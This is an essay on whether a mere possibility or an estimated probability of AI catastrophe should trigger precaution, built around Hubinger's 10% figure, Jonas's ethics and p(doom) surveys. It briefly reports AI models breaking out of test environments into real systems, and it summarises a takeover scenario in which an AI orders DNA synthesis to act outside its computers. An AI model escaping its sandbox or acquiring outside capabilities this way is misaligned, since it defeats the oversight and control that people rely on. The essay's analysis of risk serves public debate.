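# Mere Possibility or Probability: What Should Trigger Precaution Against AI Catastrophe

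## Why possibility and probability compete as grounds for precaution

Some people who call for precaution against a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it could happen, while others cite how likely it is. Evan Hubinger gave both reasons in a post on the social network X in September 2026. He leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own estimate of the chance as ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the post alongside the one that prompted it.

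That earlier post came from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and can improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that over the summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing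 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

The exchange spread much further than earlier, similar warnings. Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). A similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg also points out that reach is not evidence of truth, since a claim starts to seem plausible when people see it repeatedly, whether or not anything supports it.

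News headlines differed slightly on what Hubinger had claimed. McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) gives the probability that AI kills everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), read literally, gives the probability that it becomes possible for AI to kill everyone. A person might be nearly certain that AI will acquire such power and still think it very unlikely that anyone, or any system, will use it that way. Hubinger's post is most naturally read as giving a 10% chance of the event itself.

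Others warned without giving a number. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI. The engineer Jake Gold accepted the warning but objected to the number, arguing in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) that it is reasonable to explain how things could go wrong but irresponsible to attach a percentage with no evidence behind it.

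If a serious possibility is enough to require precaution, Hubinger's 10% is irrelevant, and someone who thinks the true figure is 1% has not yet raised an objection. But if precaution requires a probability, most of the case depends on that figure, and we have to ask where it came from. Nearly everything is possible in some sense, so a rule based on possibility alone may set no limit on what requires precaution. A probability can help a government judge how much precaution is worth paying for, but only if the estimate has some basis.

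It is easy to slide from one ground to the other. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does so within a paragraph. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He did not know how worried to be, but the stakes were high enough that he wanted as many people as possible thinking about the problem. A little later comes a calculation: if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is an expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With about 8.3 billion people alive,

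0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

The calculation is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the risk falls from 10% to 9.99% and the expected number of lives saved is about 830,000. Gowers's second reason, unlike his first, depends on this arithmetic and requires someone to estimate how much the mathematicians would achieve.

### What "could" means

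The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that use "cannot" or "could not", each true for a different reason. The reasons include the laws of nature, a locked door and the rules of chess. Three kinds of possibility matter for claims about AI.

According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is *logically* possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction.

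*Physical* possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature, which the spaceship would violate. A flight from London to New York in under an hour is physically possible, and the only reason people cannot take one is that nobody has built a plane that fast.

*Epistemic* possibility depends on what somebody knows. Something is epistemically possible if the relevant information leaves it open, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains. For a person in a room with the curtains drawn, rain and sunshine are both epistemically possible until they look outside and rule one out.

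The less a person knows, the more is epistemically possible for that person. Epistemic possibilities can even include things that could never have been true. Before chemists had done the right experiments, nobody could rule out that gold had atomic number 78, although on the usual philosophical view nothing with that number would be gold. So if "AI could kill all humans" means only that the speaker cannot rule it out, the sentence says little, and it is more easily true the less the speaker knows. Reading "could" as physical possibility adds little, since no law of nature guarantees that humanity survives.

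A decision based on possibility therefore needs more than a *mere possibility*, which is an outcome that present knowledge does not rule out but that has no further support. It needs a *grounded possibility*, which has a described mechanism and some evidence, but not necessarily a numerical probability. GDN Online noted that Hubinger's post did not spell out how AI systems might wipe people out. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), however, describes two broad ways this could happen, in which people either use very capable AI as a weapon or lose control of it.

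### What kind of probability p(doom) is

"Probability" also has more than one meaning. One is *frequency*, the share of cases in which something happens. If three in every thousand houses of a certain type burn down in a year, the yearly probability of fire is 0.3%. This figure is a fact about the houses, and an insurer who gets it wrong will lose money.

A probability can be read as a *degree of belief*, or credence, which is a measure of how confident a person is. In the usual illustration, someone whose credence in an event is 10% regards ten cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different credences without either having miscounted anything.

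AI researchers use the term p(doom) for what Scribner describes as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

All such figures are degrees of belief rather than frequencies, because there is no set of comparable cases in which to count how often AI killed everyone. Gold calls them "subjective credences", and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are reporting a gut feeling. The bet is a poor illustration, since no one would be alive to collect the winnings. Critics and defenders of p(doom) disagree about whether such a credence can still support a decision.

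The two meanings help to explain why the post caused such alarm. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside heard it as they would hear a safety warning about an aircraft. But an airliner's accident rate is calculated from recorded flights and failures, and Hubinger's number has no comparable data behind it. That does not mean the public was wrong to be alarmed. If a well-placed researcher sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die, that is disturbing news about the state of the field, whatever one thinks of the percentage.

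### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists sort situations by how much the decision-maker knows. Under *risk*, the decision-maker knows the probability of each outcome, as at a roulette table. Under *uncertainty*, the decision-maker knows what might happen but not how likely it is. A government that signs an arms treaty, for example, knows that the other side may keep it or break it, but doesn't know the odds. Under *ignorance*, the decision-maker does not even know all the possible outcomes. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s assigned no probability to damaging the ozone layer because the idea had not occurred to anyone.

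Extinction through AI is a known possible outcome, so the decision-maker is not wholly ignorant. But as Scribner says, there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and there may be routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. That makes it a case of uncertainty with some ignorance. A p(doom) figure makes it look like a case of risk, because a credence can be used in an expected-value calculation just as a roulette probability can, and the result will look equally exact.

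People use the word "risk" much more loosely outside decision theory. Christiano's "meaningful risk" has no number attached, and trade law does not require one. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) records that, in a dispute over growth hormones, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization rejected the view that a risk assessment must be quantitative and must establish a minimum degree of risk. So an official finding of "risk" may well describe what a decision theorist would call uncertainty.

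### Jonas, the precautionary principle and the trigger

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, a serious possibility of catastrophe should outweigh hopeful forecasts, even if nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. He also argued that modern technology had extended the reach of human action so far that ethics must consider its distant effects.

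The precautionary principle is a related idea in law and policy, and concerns action against a harm that science has not yet firmly established. The United Nations recognised it in the World Charter for Nature of 1982, and its most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This wording does not specify how much evidence it takes to make something a threat. Stronger versions of the principle require action, or require the developer of a technology to prove that it is safe. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), there is no universally accepted definition, and interpretations differ mainly in the degree of scientific uncertainty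 that could prompt the authorities to act.

That point of difference is the *trigger*, the condition that makes precaution required once it is met. The *measure* is what one then does. The European Commission treats the two separately. Before the precautionary principle is used, somebody must have identified potentially harmful effects, scientists must have evaluated the available data, and real uncertainty must remain after the evaluation. The authorities then decide whether to act and how, with options ranging from a binding law to a recommendation or a research project. The Commission holds that a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate and sometimes be the only possible response. Its trigger is also weaker than the one just defined, because the authorities may conclude that doing nothing is right even when the trigger is met.

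Much of the argument in September 2026 confused whether precaution was warranted with which measure to take. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty, and Gowers joined an advisory panel. Even if a critic shows that the ban would be unworkable, the danger may still call for precaution, and a person who accepts that it does need not support a ban.

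### The questions in order

Anyone who has to act on a claim like Hubinger's, or judge how someone else acted on it, faces five questions. Taking them in order saves work, since there is little point in arguing over decision rules before knowing whether there are any probabilities to put into them.

1. *What does the rule demand?* Jonas's rule covers threats to the existence of humanity, and only serious possibilities of them. A claim may fall outside it on either count.
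2. *Is there a usable number?* If a probability has enough behind it, the decision-maker can compare expected values and may not need a special rule for possibilities.
3. *Is the possibility grounded?* Without a usable number, the mechanism and the evidence for it have to carry the case.
4. *Is the argument Pascalian?* Blaise Pascal argued that an infinite reward makes it reasonable to wager on God even at poor odds. Reasoning about catastrophe is Pascalian when an enormous stake settles the choice although its probability is minute or unsupported.
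5. *Which decision rule applies?* Maximising expected value requires probabilities. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not, and there are rules in between for people who can defend a range of probabilities but no single figure.

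## What Jonas's rule says about possible catastrophe

In the preface to *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argues that people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" because modern technology puts so much at stake and they can predict its effects so poorly. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) notes that Jonas never mentions the precautionary principle, although scholars generally credit the book with laying the principle's theoretical foundation.

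Jonas argues for the rule in the second chapter. His argument is easy to misread because he uses possibilities for two purposes and sets a much lower standard for one than for the other.

### Learning from what might happen

The lower standard applies when the purpose is to find out what deserves protection. Jonas thinks people recognise an evil far more easily than a good, and often notice the good only when something threatens it. Hardly anyone praises health without having at least seen illness. But nobody has yet experienced the disasters that future technology might cause, so we have a duty to imagine them. We must also take them to heart, because the fate of people in the distant future does not frighten anyone unprompted. Jonas calls this method the *heuristics of fear*. He asks readers to be open to fear even of "merely conjectural and distant forecasts", in a passage that Ferguson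 (2025) examines closely in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*.

Jonas writes on page 29 of the English edition that knowledge of what is merely possible cannot support a prediction but is "fully adequate" for discovering ethical principles. His example is serious science fiction such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Readers can learn from Huxley's drugged and contented citizens that contentment is not all that matters, whether or not such a society will ever exist. They could learn something similar about self-government from a story in which AI governs everyone kindly and leaves them nothing to decide, even if that future is unlikely.

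This does not yet settle what to build or ban. Jonas warns that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear, and he describes fear as a useful first word in the search for the good, not the last. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear* that fear provides a motive for acting responsibly, while the obligation itself comes from Jonas's theory that being is better than non-being. Some critics have mistakenly thought that his whole ethics rests on fear.

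### Why possibilities look useless for policy

Policy needs forecasts, but Jonas acknowledges that long-range ones are poor. Society and the biosphere are too complex to calculate, people are unpredictable, and nobody can foresee an invention without already having invented it. Engineers use the best available science to make a technology work in the short term, but predicting its distant effects would take better science, which by definition nobody has.

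The policymaker is left with competing possibilities. A technology that may ruin humanity also may not, and for all anyone knows the two outcomes are equally possible. Jonas describes two responses to this uncertainty, both familiar from the debate about AI. People with an interest in a project choose the forecast that suits it. Others argue that we know too little to give up a known benefit because of an unknown danger, and that there will be time to deal with problems when they appear.

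Jonas considers the obvious answer that the harm may be so much larger than the benefit that its size makes up for a good deal of uncertainty. He accepts this argument, which is close to expected-value reasoning, but doubts that it will change many decisions, because people usually want considerable certainty before they sacrifice something they desire now to prevent a remote harm that will not affect them.

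Jonas argues that because uncertainty about the forecasts will not go away, ethics needs a principle for dealing with it that is not itself uncertain. His rule is that when forecasts conflict and the potential harm is apocalyptic, the bad forecast should carry more weight. A company can then no longer cancel out a warning just by producing an equally plausible forecast of success.

### Three reasons for putting doom first

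Jonas begins by comparing an experiment with unknown results to a shot at a target, which can hit in only one way but miss in countless ways. In small matters people can tolerate many misses for the sake of an occasional hit, and in large matters only a few. In irreversible matters that affect the whole human enterprise, they can tolerate none. Evolution involves countless errors, but they are small, and its few successes accumulate slowly. Modern technology replaces these tiny steps with a few enormous ones, so its errors are large and there is no time to correct them.

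This is an argument about probability, although Jonas gives no numbers. He claims that unknown experiments are more likely to go wrong than right, and a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence. How often an archer misses a target depends on the archer's skill, not on the number of ways to miss. Most misses are also fairly harmless. A drug that fails in trials, for example, usually leaves patients with the disease they already had. The comparison supports the rule only if a miss has some real chance of being a catastrophe, and that has to be shown for each technology separately. Evolution is also a less safe method than Jonas suggests, since most of the species it has produced are extinct.

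His point about irreversibility is stronger. Suppose that each of a hundred ventures independently carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. The chance that humanity survives all of them is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

A good average record offers little reassurance when a single loss would be final. But a developer who can test a technology in small, reversible steps can answer this argument, and the dispute is then about whether the steps really are small and reversible.

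Jonas next argues against the hope that there will be time for corrections later. He says experience shows that technical developments acquire a momentum of their own and carry people beyond what they planned. In his view, we are free to take the first step but have become slaves by the second. Theis (2019) lists several causes of this momentum, including competition, population growth, the nearly utopian vision of an ever better life, and the pursuit of power and control. Governments can act on some of these causes, so the momentum is only a tendency. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers had been selling for half a century, and later agreed to end production altogether.

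If the momentum is real, it is a reason to be vigilant at the beginning, when stopping is still easy but there is least evidence of danger. Jonas still gives possibilities of catastrophe priority over hope only if they are serious and sufficiently well founded, not mere pessimistic fantasies. Those possibilities take priority even over hopes that are at least as well founded.

His last argument is that humanity could lose the capacity evolution has given it to recognise truth, judge values and act freely. Anyone who proposes to gamble with human nature to improve it relies on that capacity to make the judgement. If it is good enough for that, it is too good to gamble with, and if it is not, the person proposing the gamble is not qualified to decide. Jonas admits that somebody could consistently refuse to justify anything and treat the matter as a game, but he is confident that we would not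 leave our fate to such a player. He regards this inheritance as infinitely valuable, so he thinks its possible loss cannot be weighed against finite gains at all.

The dilemma works best against people who want to remake humanity. (The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom has criticised Jonas as a conservative, according to Franzini Tibaldeo.) It is much weaker against an engineer who is happy with human nature and wants an AI that discovers medicines. Against the engineer, Jonas needs the claim about infinite loss. But in an expected-value calculation, an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a far-fetched route to extinction would count as much as a well-supported one. Jonas does not accept that result. In the same passage he gives precedence only to a bad forecast that is *sufficiently* evident. That condition cannot come from the size of the stake,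 because an infinite stake would make it unnecessary.

### What nobody may gamble with

Jonas bases his rule on a moral principle, which he reaches by asking how far people may gamble with what belongs to others. Strictly speaking, they may not gamble with it at all, but nobody could live that way, since almost everything we do affects other people, and so does doing nothing. Some gambling with other people's interests is therefore acceptable, provided it is not reckless, as risking something important for a trivial purpose would be.

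Jonas holds that nobody may stake everything other people have, including their lives, for personal gain. A statesman may risk a nation's existence in war to avert a terrible future, but not to win a magnificent one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Jonas concludes that this exception does not cover the great gambles of technology, since their purpose is to improve on what people already have.

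Some technology, however, is meant to avert an evil. A government might say that it must build a superintelligence before a hostile power does. Jonas adds that a statesman may not use means that could annihilate humanity, even to save the nation. A statesman who gambles only with a nation knows that humanity will go on whatever happens, and he can presume the consent of the people he represents. Nobody can presume that future people consent to their own non-existence. So if the superintelligence endangers everyone, the race against the hostile power does not justify building it.

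Jonas's argument leads to the axiom, on page 37, that "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". He compares humanity to a patient for whom imperfect palliatives are better than a promising radical cure that might be fatal. He allows an individual patient to choose the cure but holds that nobody may make that choice for humanity.

The word "essence" extends the axiom beyond extinction. Permanent subjection to machines would fall under the axiom if it destroyed the freedom and responsibility that Jonas considers essential to human beings. An AI accident that killed ten million people would not fall under it unless the accident threatened humanity as a whole, though it might well justify precaution on other grounds.

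The word "never" rules out trade-offs, so it needs a very strong justification. Jonas initially asks readers to accept the duty to future humanity as an axiom. Later he derives it from nature, arguing that living things have purposes and that a world with purposes is better than one without. Dinneen points to an endnote where Jonas concedes that this step exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, finds the derivation close to circular. People who share the preference may still doubt that it yields an absolute prohibition. They can adopt Jonas's rule as a sensible policy when the stakes are very large, but then they have to say how much benefit would justify how much danger.

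### Whether a mere possibility is enough

Guillaume believes that Jonas gives priority to worst-case scenarios and does not treat their probability as decisive, so "the perspective of what is merely possible becomes sufficient" to justify precaution. Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle in law, under which authorities manage particular risks with provisional measures that they moderate in view of economic costs and adjust as science advances. Jonas imposes an absolute duty towards the future and does not expect science ever to resolve the uncertainty. Guillaume considers the legal principle too weak for the stakes, but grants that Jonas's alternative could be difficult to reconcile with democratic procedures.

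That is a fair account of how the two differ over costs and revision, but it is less convincing about evidence, on which Jonas's own statements seem to conflict. Immediately after the axiom, he writes that mere possibilities of this order are unacceptable risks, and that no opposing possibility makes them more acceptable. He adds that we should treat something doubtful but possible as if it were certain. This reverses the method of Descartes, who treated anything open to doubt as if it were false, and Jonas also likens it to Pascal's wager. Yet he also rules out pessimistic fantasies and requires a sufficiently evident forecast, and his advice to treat the doubtful as certain applies only to possibilities of a particular kind.

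These statements are compatible if "mere" means that nobody has shown the outcome to be probable, rather than that nothing supports it. On this reading, a possibility must meet some standard of evidence before the rule applies. Once it does, the lack of a probability does not justify ignoring it, and no expected benefit can outweigh it. This reading seems better than Guillaume's, which gives the words about pessimistic fantasies no function and would extend the rule to any story that ends in extinction, including stories in which the precaution causes the extinction.

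Likelihood seems to play some part too. Later in the chapter, Jonas considers the suggestion that something like lethal pollution could wipe out humanity only through a very improbable combination of very improbable blunders, and that we should therefore not regard it as a serious possibility. He grants this, at least for the moment. If extreme improbability can keep a possibility from being serious, then applying the rule requires a rough judgement of likelihood, though not a figure. Someone with good grounds for putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a trillion could reasonably deny that the rule applies, which would be much harder for someone who puts it at 1%.

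The weight of a hopeful forecast also depends on whether it contradicts the warning. AI could cure cancer and later kill everyone, so a forecast of the cure is consistent with the warning, and Jonas gives the warning priority however great the benefit. But a forecast that researchers will learn to control AI contradicts the warning. Evidence for that forecast makes the catastrophe less well founded, and the decision-maker has to take it into account before the rule can apply.

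Jonas does not say how much support is sufficient, and he does not think philosophers can supply it. Dinneen reports him as saying that the philosopher can only listen to the scientists about where nature's limits lie. We cannot wait for events to settle the matter either. People make a prophecy of doom "to avert its coming", as Jonas puts it in a line Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, and if they succeed, the outcome will not show whether the warning was justified or a false alarm.

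### Jonas in arguments about AI

Authors who apply Jonas to present dangers sometimes omit his qualification. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), a Spanish-language paper on existential risk, summarises the heuristics of fear as a call for disproportionate attention to the worst possible scenarios, without distinguishing those supported by evidence from those with none. The omission does no harm when we want to learn what we value, but a policymaker who used this summary to choose which technologies to halt would have no way of knowing where to stop.

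In *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, the Brazilian philosopher Henriques (2025) applies the rule directly to AI to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for far too little. In *Time* he called instead for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, tracking of all the specialised chips sold and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres that break the rules.

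Henriques says he lacks the technical competence to defend Yudkowsky's claims about AI, so he relies on Jonas instead. He writes that the danger is only possible, but that on Jonas's terms this should already be reason enough to pause. If the critics of AI are right and development continues, you and your children die and future generations are never born. If the enthusiasts are right and the world pauses anyway, it loses only some technological progress and capitalist competition. Henriques doubts that a pause will happen, because companies and states are racing one another. Jonas makes a similar point about momentum.

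Yudkowsky argues that catastrophe is probable, not merely possible. In a passage Henriques quotes, he says the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that literally everyone will die, and he expressly denies that he means a remote chance. He also describes how this could happen. He says nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people, and an AI that didn't care could email DNA sequences to laboratories that produce proteins to order, and so build artificial life forms outside its computers. He adds that researchers who failed at the first attempt could not learn from their mistake, because they would be dead.

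Whether or not Yudkowsky is right, Jonas's qualification calls for this kind of support. Henriques reports it but does not defend it, and he never mentions the qualification. His argument would therefore apply equally to a danger with no mechanism or evidence behind it. He could have made a stronger case by using Jonas to explain why a well-founded danger should outweigh the promised benefits, and relying on technical experts to show that the danger is well founded.

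His comparison of the two errors also makes precaution look safer than it is. Delaying AI could lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines, though Jonas would not let that decide the matter. He would have to take the air strikes more seriously, because bombing another country's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Such a war is an *opposing possibility*, a catastrophe that the precaution itself might cause. If there is a serious possibility that it would end humanity, the axiom forbids the air strikes as firmly as it forbids the AI. A pause that governments agreed on and enforced without air strikes would be closer to the palliatives Jonas recommends.

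Henriques offers one piece of evidence that does not come from Yudkowsky. In a 2022 survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of 10% for the probability that humans will fail to stop future AI systems from causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If mere possibility were enough, Henriques would not need to mention this figure. Under Jonas's qualification, it could help show that the danger is serious, if the experts had some basis for their answers.

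## Checking whether a p(doom) figure can support a decision

The 10% that Henriques cites comes from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016 began surveying AI researchers about the future of their field. Anyone considering relying on this or any other p(doom) should check which outcome and period it covers, how it was estimated, whether people who make such estimates have a good track record, and how much the figure changes under different assumptions. Checking the outcome and period takes a few minutes and often shows that two people who seem to disagree are answering different questions.

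### Which outcome, and by when

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that definitions of "doom" vary. It lists Christiano at 46%, the number he gave in an April 2023 blog post for the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance that most people die in those ten years at 20%, which a journalist could also quote as his p(doom).

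The same gap appears when forecasters answer as a group. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts' median estimates there were 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100 and 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period by then. Someone applying Jonas's rule needs the 3%, because humanity can survive a catastrophe that kills a tenth of its population.

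Phrases that bundle outcomes cause more trouble. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes the bracketed words of the title, a phrase of Samuel Marks's, could refer to. Permanent loss of human control is the usual candidate. A respondent who thinks life under benevolent machines would be pleasant may exclude it while another includes it, and their estimates then go into the same average.

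The word "catastrophe" can mean something much smaller. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. That sounds worse than anything Hubinger wrote, but according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold.

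Time spans are just as easy to get wrong. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an attack on p(doom), changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. The danger is unlikely to be constant, and people who expect AI to grow more powerful would put most of it in the later years, which makes the mistake larger.

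A figure also depends on what its author expects people to do about the danger. If a researcher says 2% because she expects strict regulation, a minister who cites her figure as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it. The MIT researchers avoided this problem by asking experts twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic measures.

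### How someone arrived at the number

Most p(doom) figures are one person's judgement, and that person seldom explains what it is based on. A survey averages many judgements, which evens out individual quirks but cannot add evidence that the respondents lacked.

AI Impacts ran its best-known survey in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each answered one of four versions of a question about the probability of extinction or a similar outcome. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. Means were higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. For one version, which 1,321 people answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

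Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If people like him decline, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of people who answered a first question finished the survey. It also found the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

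People who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. This is good evidence against the charge that worried researchers skewed the result, but it also means that study probably contributed little to the answer, which makes it hard to treat the 5% as an expert estimate. Some respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In a separate survey in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and some 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Estimates based on a calculation would not change that much with the format.

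Researchers' forecasts of AI progress are also inconsistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2023 respondents' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about machines that could do people's jobs or the full automation of labour.

A p(doom) figure also depends on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which they adapted from the AI Impacts survey.

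For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind their differing estimates, and received 111 responses. Respondents fell roughly into two camps, one that regards AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off and one that expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

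Field suggests that better explanations of AI safety might change minds. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already think a danger is real are more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme. Either way, a low figure is weak evidence if it comes from somebody who has never encountered the main argument for a high one, as is a high figure from somebody who has encountered no objections.

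The Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists in particular dangers and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. From June to October 2022 they exchanged arguments, and the organisers paid them for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure.

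The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the first results, which came with 1.7 million words of written reasons. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the May and June 2026 round, the median expert gave a 0.3% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

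| Study | Respondents | Outcome caused by AI | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
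| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Longitudinal panel, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 5% |

The 12% and 5% figures came from different groups of people, so the fall does not show that experts have become calmer. Even careful organisers can misdescribe what they measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one set of answers as the probabilities of different scenarios of AI progress, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would pick each scenario. The Institute corrected the result after readers complained.

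### Whether the forecaster has a relevant record

People trust weather forecasters because they can compare thousands of forecasts with the actual weather. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, so the best available substitute is a forecaster's record on questions whose answers are now known.

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%,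 compared with 24.6% for specialists.

The Institute found almost no correlation between individual participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. So even if the superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the scores don't support concluding that they also underestimated how soon it could become dangerous, or that their low p(doom) should go up.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. The 2025 panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading forecasters still gave only a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve one that year, and that it did so within months. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field in which techniques that work elsewhere seem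 to fail. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, while outside experts had underestimated the pace of progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

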